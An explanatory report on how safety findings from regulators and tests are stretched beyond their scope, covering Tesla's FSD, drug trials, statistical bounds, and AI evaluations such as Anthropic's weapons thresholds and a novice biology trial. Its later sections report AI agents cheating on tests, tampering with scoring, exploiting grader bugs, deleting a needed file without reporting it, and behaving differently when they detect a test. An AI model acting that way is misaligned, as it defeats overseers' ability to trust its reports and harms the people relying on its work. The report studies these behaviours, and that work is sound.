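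Citing a regulator gives a company the support of an authority that has no product to sell. Tesla used official findings when responding to a driver's death, Boehringer Ingelheim when responding to reports of fatal bleeding, and Johnson & Johnson when responding to asbestos in a bottle of baby powder. Outside support is most valuable at such times, which suggests a motive. It doesn't prove one, because that is also when the public most wants to know what regulators have found.

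These cases also can't show how common the practice is. They are well known because somebody objected, and a company that cites a finding accurately attracts no attention. Baethge and Jergas left out studies of advertisements, so their error rate does not cover company claims.

An agency may overstate a finding to defend itself, but the evidence for this is weak. People will blame an agency if a product it approved turns out to be dangerous, so it may be tempted to defend the approval in stronger terms than its file supports. RDW's change from "safer than" to "at least as safe as" is consistent with this, but RDW may simply have been trying to write clearly for the public. Fear of blame can also make an agency more cautious. NHTSA's standard disclaimer, for example, protects it if a defect turns up after it closes an investigation.

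People can also overstate evidence when they have nothing to gain. In a BMJ article about the Porter and Jick letter, Becker and Fiellin (2017) attributed part of the US opioid crisis to faulty reasoning and cognitive bias.

### When outsiders can't see the evidence

A reader has to go back to the source to recover a dropped limit. Chen and colleagues found that writers cite papers more accurately when the papers are free to read. They adjusted for field, year and several other factors, but free papers may differ from the rest in ways they did not account for.

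Confidentiality is a much bigger obstacle than a paywall, since a reader can usually pay for a paper. Quality Control Systems Corp. had to sue for the Autopilot records before it could find the missing miles. Greenberg requested 27 grant proposals under the Freedom of Information Act and received nine. Nobody outside the authorities can yet check RDW's comparison of Teslas with and without Full Self-Driving. Secrecy can let errors survive in cases like these, but nobody can count how many remain hidden.

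Publishing a finding's limits is not enough if people don't read them. NHTSA's footnotes were public from the start. Porter and Jick stated in their five-sentence letter that the patients were in hospital, and the journal did not attach a warning about how others were citing the letter until 2017.

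## When is it sound to use a finding for a question it was not made to answer?

Refusing to apply any finding beyond its original scope would prevent the mistakes described so far, but it would also make it hard to decide anything. Doctors prescribe drugs to patients who were not in the trials, and people drive on roads where no car was tested. Whether such reuse is sound depends on how the new question differs from the original one and on what the original investigators could have detected.

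### The case for reuse

The alternative to reusing a finding is often to have no evidence. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* points out that money, time, infrastructure and ethics can rule out repeating a study in a new population. For example, if a trial has shown that a drug saves lives, few doctors would withhold it from half their patients to repeat the trial in their own country.

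Borrowed evidence can be better than evidence gathered for the purpose. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), a guide to a widely used system for rating medical evidence, gives the example of dialysis patients choosing a new heart valve. A mechanical valve, unlike a tissue valve, requires long-term treatment with a blood thinner. Studies comparing the two valves in these patients were too weak to show much about bleeding, so reviewers turned to five randomised trials that compared the blood thinner warfarin with placebo in other kinds of patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent on warfarin. The reviewers marked this evidence down because the patients differed, but they still had more confidence in it than in the direct studies.

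Pooling trials is especially useful for rare harms, which a single trial is usually too small to measure. One team combined trials of corticosteroids in sepsis, pneumonia and acute respiratory distress syndrome to estimate the side effects precisely. A drug's side effects are likely to be similar in two diseases even if it works for only one of them.

Regulators save work in the same way. The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages them to use each other's assessments, a practice known as reliance. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) adopts WHO's definition, in which an authority gives "significant weight" to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. A small agency can then spend its time on work that no foreign agency will do for it, such as monitoring products in local use. According to WHO slides from late 2025, 38 products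 had been registered through WHO's reliance scheme for diagnostic tests, after an average of 71 days.

Reliance on another regulator's decision comes with conditions, however. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority offers a shorter review for devices that a recognised foreign authority has approved, but only if the intended use in Singapore is essentially the same as the one approved abroad. It can still ask for more information, and it makes the final decision. Recognition, in which an authority accepts a foreign decision with little or no review, requires evidence that meeting the foreign requirements is enough to meet the authority's own.

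### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work here"

Even an ideal randomised trial establishes only that a treatment "works somewhere", as the philosopher Nancy Cartwright puts it in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011). A positive result means that the treatment caused the outcome in at least some participants. But a doctor or government needs to know that it will work for their own patients or population.

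Cartwright thinks it is more useful to understand why a treatment works than to check, as is usually advised, that the new setting resembles the old one. She finds that check difficult because researchers run trials precisely when they do not know all the factors that matter, so they cannot easily tell whether two settings share them. The Heimlich manoeuvre, which clears a blocked airway, depends on anatomy that almost everyone shares, so nobody needs to test it again in each country.

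Even a reliable treatment helps patients only under the right conditions. *When randomization is not enough* uses Cartwright's idea to explain why trials of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, have had conflicting results. The drugs have stable effects on the body, such as lowering the heart's demand for oxygen, but whether they help patients depends on the population and the health system.

In *EBP*, Cartwright and Marcellesi state two conditions that together would justify concluding that a treatment that worked in one population will work in another. The outcome must have the same causes, working in the same way, in both populations, and the new population must include some people of the kind that the treatment helped. Weaker conditions would also suffice, and Cartwright and Marcellesi concede that theirs are too abstract to help much in practice, but the conditions at least specify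 what "similar" has to mean.

A finding of safety is harder to apply to a new population than a finding of benefit. Cartwright and Marcellesi count a treatment as working in a population if it works for one kind of person there, even if it harms another. Some antidepressants, for example, are believed to help some teenagers and harm others. But a claim that a product is safe is false if the product seriously harms any kind of user. Harm found in one group is therefore a reason to warn other groups, as with the steroids, but finding no harm in one group is much weaker evidence about the rest.

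### Grading the mismatch

Users of GRADE, the system that Guyatt and colleagues describe, rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They first specify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome they want to know about. If the available studies differ from these in a way likely to change the size of the effect, the evidence is indirect, and users lower its rating by one level or sometimes two.

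The same study can be direct evidence for one decision and indirect evidence for another. In a trial with more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden, researchers invited some people to have a colonoscopy and found that the invitation reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 18 percent. That is direct evidence for a government considering an invitation programme. It is only indirect evidence for a patient who intends to go and wants to know the effect of the examination itself, because many of those invited never went. An analysis of the Norwegian participants put that effect at 45 percent, though with a greater risk of bias. Similarly, NHTSA's crash rates for Teslas were based on whether a car had Autosteer, not on whether the driver was using it.

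The table gives GRADE's view of how likely each kind of mismatch is to matter, with an example from the cases above.

| What differs | Likelihood of lowering the grade | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | The Medicare patients on Pradaxa were older than those in FDA's first query |
| Intervention, including its version | Intermediate | Tesla's FSD software differs between the United States and Europe |
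| Comparator | Substantial, if an effective alternative already exists | Tesla compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is much older |
| Outcome | High, if researchers measured a stand-in | Tesla counted hard braking instead of crashes |

Drug companies have some control over what a new treatment is compared with. Guyatt and colleagues cite a review of 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Seven of the trials began enrolling patients into a control group after another trial had shown that a better treatment existed. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven.

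A finding can also become indirect evidence even if the product has not changed. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and WHO recommended them. The omicron variant then replaced the earlier virus, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. Without a new trial, the guideline panel judged that the earlier trials were now very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs.

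GRADE's relaxed approach to differences between populations is open to dispute. Guyatt and colleagues argue that a treatment's relative effect seldom differs much between kinds of patients. Cartwright and Marcellesi objected that an earlier version of this advice had no justification and covered only biology, leaving out people's behaviour and surroundings. GRADE's default seems reasonable for many drugs, but Pradaxa is an exception, since its risk of gastrointestinal bleeding relative to warfarin rises with age. Even when the relative effect is constant, the number of people harmed can vary widely. A drug that doubles the risk of bleeding causes one extra bleed per 1,000 patients if the usual rate is one per 1,000, and 20 extra if the usual rate is 20.

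The outcome of using a driver-assistance system depends heavily on behaviour and surroundings, so anyone who wants to reuse a finding about one should have to show that the populations are similar enough.

### Reweighting a result for a new population

If an effect differs between groups, and researchers have measured it in each one, they can sometimes calculate what it would be in a population with a different mix. Two computer scientists, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. Their transport formula for this case is:

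P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z), summed over every z

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. P refers to the trial population and P′ to the new one, and "do" means that researchers assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The formula multiplies the trial result for each age group by that group's share of the new population, then adds up the products.

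Suppose a trial compares a new blood thinner with an old one. The invented numbers below show how many extra serious bleeds the new drug causes per 1,000 patients, with a minus sign for fewer.

| Age | Extra bleeds per 1,000 patients | Share of trial patients | Share of new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | −3 | 90% | 40% |
| 75 and over | +9 | 10% | 60% |

- In the trial: 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 9 = −1.8
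- In the new population: 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 9 = +4.2

The manufacturer could truthfully report that patients in the trial bled less on the new drug. A health service with older patients should expect more bleeding, and it can learn this from the same trial. *Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention* describes a real case in which researchers used such methods to apply the results of a school trial to young people in a national English survey.

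Now suppose the trial admitted nobody over 85, and people over 85 make up 20 percent of the new population. The +9 then applies only to patients aged 75 to 84, who make up 40 percent. The sum becomes 0.4 × (−3) + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × (unknown), or 2.4 plus a fifth of a number nobody has measured. The total is 10.4 if the oldest patients have 40 extra bleeds per 1,000, but −0.6 if they have 15 fewer, which would make the new drug the better one. A larger trial in younger patients would not supply the missing number. Snow-covered roads could leave a similar gap in the evidence for FSD in Finland, since RDW says it tested the system in extreme weather but does not mention snow.

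The formula also works only if people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this condition can fail when researchers use a stand-in for age, such as language skills. If skills differ only because New Yorkers learn the language younger, the difference is unrelated to the drug's effect, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the difference in skills reflects a difference in age, reweighting may be needed. The data on skills can look identical in both situations, so researchers need to know why the populations differ as well as how much.

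This simple formula also doesn't work if the treatment changes the variable used for weighting. For example, FSD affects how often a car brakes hard, so an analyst could not use the formula to adjust crash rates for hard braking. Other formulas handle such cases, but they need further assumptions about what causes what.

### How much "no incidents" can rule out

Many broad safety claims rest on a search that found nothing. A simple calculation called the rule of three gives the highest rate of a problem that is still reasonably compatible with such a result. Suppose that each of n items has the same probability p of showing the problem, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

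- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If the regulator had tested the brakes of 200 Alders and found no fault, the bound would be 3/200, or 1.5 percent, so as many as 900 of the 60,000 cars could still have the fault. For FDA's 150 talc products without detectable asbestos, the bound would be 2 percent if FDA had chosen them at random.

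The rule also works for distance. RDW reported about 24 million kilometres of Dutch driving with FSD "without any relevant incidents". Dividing three by that distance shows that the record is compatible with any rate up to about 125 relevant incidents per billion kilometres.

Suppose first that a relevant incident means a fatal crash. *Road traffic deaths*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, reports 759 deaths in 2025. If we assume a round figure of 140 billion kilometres a year for motor vehicles in the Netherlands, that is about 5.4 deaths per billion kilometres. The upper bound for FSD is 23 times that rate.

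The true gap is probably wider. The 759 deaths include some that involved no car, and CBS's *More road traffic deaths in 2025* reports that 118 of the dead were male cyclists aged 70 or over. One crash can also kill several people, so there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths.

At a rate of 5.4 deaths per billion kilometres, 24 million kilometres of driving would lead to 0.13 deaths on average, with an 88 percent chance of none. A system ten times as dangerous would still have about a 27 percent chance of no deaths over that distance. Bringing the upper bound down to 5.4 would take about 555 million kilometres without a death. The trade site EVwire reported that European owners were driving about 1 million kilometres a day with FSD, and at that pace it would take about 18 months. But a system exactly as safe as the average would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death,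 so a death along the way would not show that it was worse than average.

Driving 24 million kilometres without a "relevant incident" would be much more informative if the term included minor collisions, which are far more common than serious ones. RDW has not defined it. Reuters' *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026) changed the term to "serious incidents", which may be what RDW meant.

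Tesla's figures suggest that RDW does not count every collision. *Netherlands* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla recorded three collisions with FSD in the Netherlands between 10 April and 5 June, over 23.6 million kilometres. This must be largely the same driving that RDW described less than two weeks later. Tesla counts a collision if an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h.

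All three collisions happened on non-highway roads, where FSD drove 7.0 million kilometres. Tesla reports 109 collisions in 152.9 million kilometres of manual driving on such roads, and concludes that FSD is 1.6 times safer there. At the manual rate, FSD would average about five collisions over its 7.0 million kilometres, but would have three or fewer about one time in four, so the difference could easily be luck.

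None of these calculations correct for conditions that the driving did not include. The Dutch drivers covered their kilometres in about two months of spring and early summer. They had only just started using the system and may have been paying more attention than they will after a year.

### How much a closed investigation can prove

The rule of three applies only if the search would have noticed the problem, and Bayes' rule shows how much weaker the evidence is if investigators rely on complaints instead. The numbers here are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the method.

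Suppose that 30 percent of the car models a regulator investigates really have the suspected defect. The regulator closes 95 percent of its investigations into sound models without finding a defect, and also 60 percent of those into defective ones, because their drivers rarely complain. Out of 1,000 investigations, it closes 665 of the 700 into sound models and 180 of the 300 into defective ones. The probability that a model has the defect, given that the regulator closed the file, is therefore:

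180 ÷ (180 + 665) = 0.21

The closed investigation has reduced the probability of a defect from 30 to 21 percent. If the regulator had used a track test that only 5 percent of defective models would pass, it would have closed only 15 of the 300 files on defective models, and the probability would have fallen to about 2 percent. The regulator would record "closed, no defect found" in either case.

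The final probability of a defect can be low even when the investigation revealed little. If only 2 percent of models already had the defect, the weak investigation would lower that to about 1.3 percent. A company could then correctly say that its car was very unlikely to have the defect, but nearly all of the reassurance would come from the defect being rare rather than from the regulator's investigation.

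A pass is evidence that a product is sound only to the extent that sound products pass more often than defective ones. For a question outside the investigation's scope, such as whether the Alder's airbags work, sound and defective products may pass equally often. If so, the closed file should not change anyone's estimate.

Outsiders seldom know what share of defective products would pass a regulator's review. Regulators could estimate it by taking products that later proved defective, such as the General Motors cars with the faulty ignition switch, and counting how many had passed an earlier review. That count would miss defects that nobody ever found.

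### Checks before reusing a finding

1. State the new question and compare it with the original decision question. List every difference in product version, population, conditions, outcome and comparator.
2. For each difference, give a reason why the result should still hold, preferably one based on how the product works. "Nobody has shown that it matters" is a weak reason, especially for software and for products that depend on their users' behaviour.
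3. Check that the original evidence covers every important group and condition in the new setting. If one is missing, collect evidence on it or exclude it from the claim.
4. If the finding is that nothing was wrong, find out what the investigators counted and how likely they were to detect a real problem. Work out the highest rate they could have missed, and compare it with the rate that would be unacceptable.
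5. Go back to the original assessment. If several authorities relied on the same tests, count those tests once.
6. Look for newer evidence, including evidence against the claim, and keep the conclusion as weak as the original.

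## What do AI safety evaluations establish?

For a new drug, the company runs the trials and the FDA decides whether they are good enough. An AI developer often tests its own model, sets the threshold for concern and judges whether the model has crossed it. How much its finding establishes depends on how well the tests represent the danger and which users, tools and tasks they covered.

### Who tests the models

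Developers test a model to decide whether to release it and which safeguards it needs. Outsiders supply some of the evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's November 2026 models, discusses tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a report by METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do. Neither organization decides whether Anthropic releases a model.

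Other outside work is not tied to a particular release. AISI and NIST, the US government's standards agency, study how tests go wrong. Academic and non-profit researchers run experiments to find out whether a suspected risk needs more attention. The security company Gray Swan publishes scores businesses can use to choose a model.

Outsiders need developers' cooperation to test models before release. One person quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side", and blamed this dependence for short testing periods and limited access. Testing a model after release avoids the problem but comes too late to affect the release decision.

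### How Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic bases its weapons thresholds on threats. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns replacing the specialists needed for a novel weapon.

Nobody can test either threat directly without making a weapon, so Anthropic chooses stand-in tasks. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists three main kinds: expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help; uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it; and automated tests, in which the model works through problems by itself.

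To evaluate Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked participants to complete demanding projects with the model's help. One involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. Graders scored the participants' reports. This is a reasonable way to study advanced scientific work safely, but it assumes that a model helps about as much with these projects as it would with developing a weapon.

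Testers also have to draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, which is called elicitation. If they do this badly, they may conclude that the model lacks an ability it has. Participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the tools and products around the model. Their reports may therefore understate what the model could do for a team with better software or more time.

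The system card results that Mowshowitz quotes were mixed. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overstated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

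The large time savings are based on people's estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model. The low feasibility scores are more relevant to CB-2, since producing an unworkable plan quickly does not replace a specialist. Those scores also depend on the graders' opinions, because nobody carried out the plans.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have led to the opposite decision. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His agreement carries some weight, because in the same review he rejected Anthropic's decision on a different threshold. But he relied on Anthropic's results and ran no new tests, so his review adds no independent evidence about what the model can do.

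Anthropic has moved away from treating thresholds as pass-or-fail tests. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, explains that the policy adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall risk assessment. Mythos Preview had already reached the top of many of the concrete tests, which left more to judgement.

In July, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, it wrote that it did "judge" Claude Mythos 5.1 to have them. The July sentence is weaker evidence that the model has those capabilities, because a company can treat a model as dangerous merely as a precaution.

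Anthropic may also add protection against a threat without judging that a model has crossed the threshold for it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic did this for novel weapons with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

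The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used in the trial was harmless. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

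People in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) as the main outcome.

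| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

We can learn little from the main result, because only nine people succeeded. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate by the two ends of the interval gives a success rate with AI between about 2 and 17 percent. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

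Such a result should change a reader's mind only a little. Suppose a reader thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it had no effect. The trial would find no significant difference 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95 percent of the time if it had no effect. By Bayes' rule, a non-significant result alone should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 percent to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40 percent. The actual counts would lower it somewhat further, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without.

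Other results suggest that the AI models gave some help. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value under the model, was 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned beforehand.

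The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

### What the trial can and cannot support

The trial supports the claim that leading models in mid-2025 did not enable most novices to complete this work within eight weeks. It also provides moderate evidence against very large effects on a typical task. Most of the secondary results suggest that the models helped novices a little, so the trial does not show that they gave no help.

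The evidence is much weaker for newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were the most recent models in the trial, and both came out while it was under way. Mythos 5.2 followed about 15 months later. A better model could avoid mistakes such as incorrect DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models had already reduced these errors. Models may improve more slowly at teaching someone to handle cells, since that depends less on knowing the right answer.

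The trial did not cover skilled users. An expert can spot a bad suggestion and ask a better question, so the model could help an expert more than a novice, or help with different things. The trial therefore has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns specialist work. It is more relevant to CB-1, but the match is imperfect. CB-1 covers people with basic technical training, and 18 percent of the participants came from the humanities or other fields outside science and engineering.

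The 5.2 percent is also not the chance that a novice could make a weapon. The researchers supplied a working laboratory, split the work into separate tasks and simplified the DNA assembly, which made success easier. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, several helpers and better AI tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from advanced models.

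The trial also tested the models without their safety filters, so it measured how much help they could give but did not show how much the public versions would give. Finding out whether an AI product will assist with a dangerous request requires a separate test of its safeguards.

### How often do AI agents cheat?

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as editing files or running programs. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team still needed and did not report it.

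Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. Small differences near the top of the ranking may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for chance to explain.

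An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated 4 percent of the time in every scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would have reason to avoid the first model. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so readers can look for such patterns.

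Each score applies only to the model version tested. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, so the claim that "Claude rarely cheats" is too broad. A low score is also not evidence of general safety. Another Gray Swan benchmark tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read, and Google's newest models were among the best on it.

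Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". It therefore has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with some of the developers it ranks, though that does not make the tracker's results wrong.

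### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam has poor construct validity if its questions are so confusing that it mostly measures reading comprehension.

Hong and colleagues describe a similar problem with biology benchmarks. Experts write the questions in technical language, but people often take the scores as a sign of how much a model would help novices. A model that answers experts' questions correctly can still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask, so a score that measures the model's knowledge well could be a poor measure of its help to novices.

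Cheating also weakens construct validity, because a model that reads the answer from a file it was not meant to open shows some skill, but not the one the test is named for. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* later reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

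In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks and built a system that searches for them automatically. Finding a flaw does not show how many past scores it affected. The US agency NIST counted instances of cheating in its old test records and had people confirm them, but warned that its software could have missed some and that the figures were not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

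How much an inflated score matters depends on the decision it is used for. If a model cheats on a test of dangerous ability, the developer may add unnecessary safeguards, which is usually safer than adding too few. A business that relies on an inflated score on a test of useful work may give the model a job it can't do.

A benchmark can also become too easy. Axios reports that many leading models score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that evaluators struggle to measure their abilities. Once every model scores near the maximum, evaluators cannot tell from the test whether the newest one is slightly or much more capable than the last.

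External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, tasks and conditions outside the test. It is separate from construct validity. Hong and colleagues' trial has good construct validity because they measured laboratory success by checking what people had actually produced, but the trial covered one kind of user in one laboratory. Gray Swan could repeat its 25 scenarios thousands of times and learn precisely how often a model cheats in them, but still not know whether the scenarios resemble the work that a hospital or a bank would give the model.

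### Why AI results go out of date quickly

AI companies often replace a model before researchers can finish a careful study of it. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and Anthropic has since released several more capable models.

Careful human trials are especially hard to keep current. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted how heavily Anthropic's CB-2 assessment relies on tests that people must carry out. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for that threshold since May 2026. Automated tests are quicker to repeat, but they can't show how a person would use the model's advice in a laboratory.

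A product can also change while the model and its name stay the same. In August 2026, two months after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic revised the safeguards that pass some biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the safeguards did this about 85 percent less often after the update. Anthropic was trying to stop blocking harmless questions, so the drop does not show that the safeguards became weaker against dangerous ones. But a test of how the June version handled biology questions no longer described the version people were using after the update.

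Results also depend on the wording of the prompt and the tools a model can use. A small change to a prompt can alter how often a model cheats. Better software for searching literature or analysing DNA could make an existing model more useful to an attacker. A finding that a model is below a threshold can therefore become outdated without any change to the model.

Developers sometimes correct a system card after publishing it. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, which had described the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low" rather than "very low", as in the body of the card. It also admitted that it had misdescribed how it graded one benchmark. Anyone citing a system card should therefore check the version date as well as the model name.

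Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, repeating the test will make the result more precise but no better as a guide to ordinary use.

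## Have AI test results been presented as general proof of safety?

Companies have cited tests of AI products much as Tesla and Boehringer Ingelheim cited regulators' findings. The best-documented cases involve products built for one job, such as scoring job applicants or detecting weapons. In these cases, the companies mainly cited tests by outsiders they had hired, not by regulators. Developers of general-purpose models can also mislead readers by reporting a "safety" score that mostly reflects how capable the model is.

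### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) after critics said its algorithms were biased. The audit was private, and HireVue was not required to commission it.

ORCAA examined one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored these candidates in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability, and employers used the scores to decide whom to interview or reject. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the software accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but predicting those scores is different from predicting who will do the job well.

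The auditors wrote that their review was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". They did not cover HireVue's custom assessments for individual employers, which may predict sales or job performance. They also accepted HireVue's word that it had made the promised fixes. HireVue had not yet studied whether regional accents affected scores.

In January 2021, HireVue announced that ORCAA's audit had concluded that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA had written "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones. By replacing "The" with its own name, HireVue made the conclusion sound as if it covered all its assessments.

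HireVue also called the audited product "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and had encouraged the company to choose a challenging case because the auditors would learn more from it. Passing a hard test can be more reassuring than passing an easy one, but it doesn't show how HireVue's other products would perform.

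HireVue stated that the audit concerned early-career hiring, and it linked to the report. But to download the report, a critic whose article Low (2021) reposted had to agree not to share it. The critic accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" but, because of this agreement, could not quote the passages that supported the accusation. HireVue did not respond to the critic's questions before publication.

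### Evolv's stadium test

Evolv makes walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects such as keys and laptops. In 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the public University of Southern Mississippi, tested them at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. NCS4 is not a regulator. Evolv paid for the test, according to *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* by IPVM, a research firm that covers security technology.

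The public report gave the scanners 2.84 out of 3. In a March 2022 blog post, Evolv presented this score as "third party validation" of its "high-performance weapons detection" and "low false alarm rates", and called NCS4 "fully independent". The company added that the scanners might not suit every facility, but that a good result at a stadium was a promising sign for smaller ones.

A longer private report was less favorable, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. It gave the scanners only 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, which they missed in 42 percent of 24 walkthroughs. With 10 misses in so few tests, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 60 percent. The scanners detected many types of gun every time, but NBC Chicago reported that two very small handguns got through on two attempts.

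The headline score could not have revealed the problem with knives, because it was an average over 41 areas. IPVM found that these included whether the indicator lights worked. If every area counted equally, a scanner that scored zero for large knives and the full 3 in each of the other 40 areas would average 2.93, which is higher than Evolv's actual score.

IPVM reported that Evolv had largely written the test criteria and had deleted unfavourable findings from drafts of the report. NCS4 denied that Evolv edited the report directly, saying the company had used tracked changes only to give feedback. Evolv said it had not asked for any scores to be changed, but IPVM found that Evolv's marketing chief had asked NCS4 to delete one.

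Evolv argued that publishing the details would help people get weapons past its scanners. That is a good reason not to name the knives the scanners miss, but a weaker reason to withhold the overall miss rate, which BBC News published without naming the knives.

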